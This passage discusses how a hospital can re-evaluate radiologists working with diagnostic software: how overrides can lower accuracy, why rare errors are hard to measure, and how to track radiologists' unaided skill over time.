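The hospital should repeat the test whenever the software changes. If an update makes the software 99% accurate and the radiologists still wrongly override 2% of its right answers, they will make the results less accurate even if they catch every error, because in 1,000 cases they would fix 10 results and spoil about 20.

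Rare errors are also harder to test for. At 99% accuracy, a realistic set of 1,000 scans contains only 10 mistakes, too few to measure well what share the radiologists catch. Planting more mistakes would keep the radiologists unusually alert. It might be better to slip an occasional old scan with a known error into their ordinary work over several months, with a safeguard to keep the results out of patients' records.

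Every repeat of the evaluation should also test the radiologists without the software. Suppose that a year later the team still gets 961 scans right, but the radiologists alone have dropped from 900 to 870. Augmentation has risen from 6.1 to 9.1 points, but patients get no more correct readings than before, and the hospital has a weaker backup if the software fails. The hospital could then set aside some scans each week for radiologists to read by themselves.
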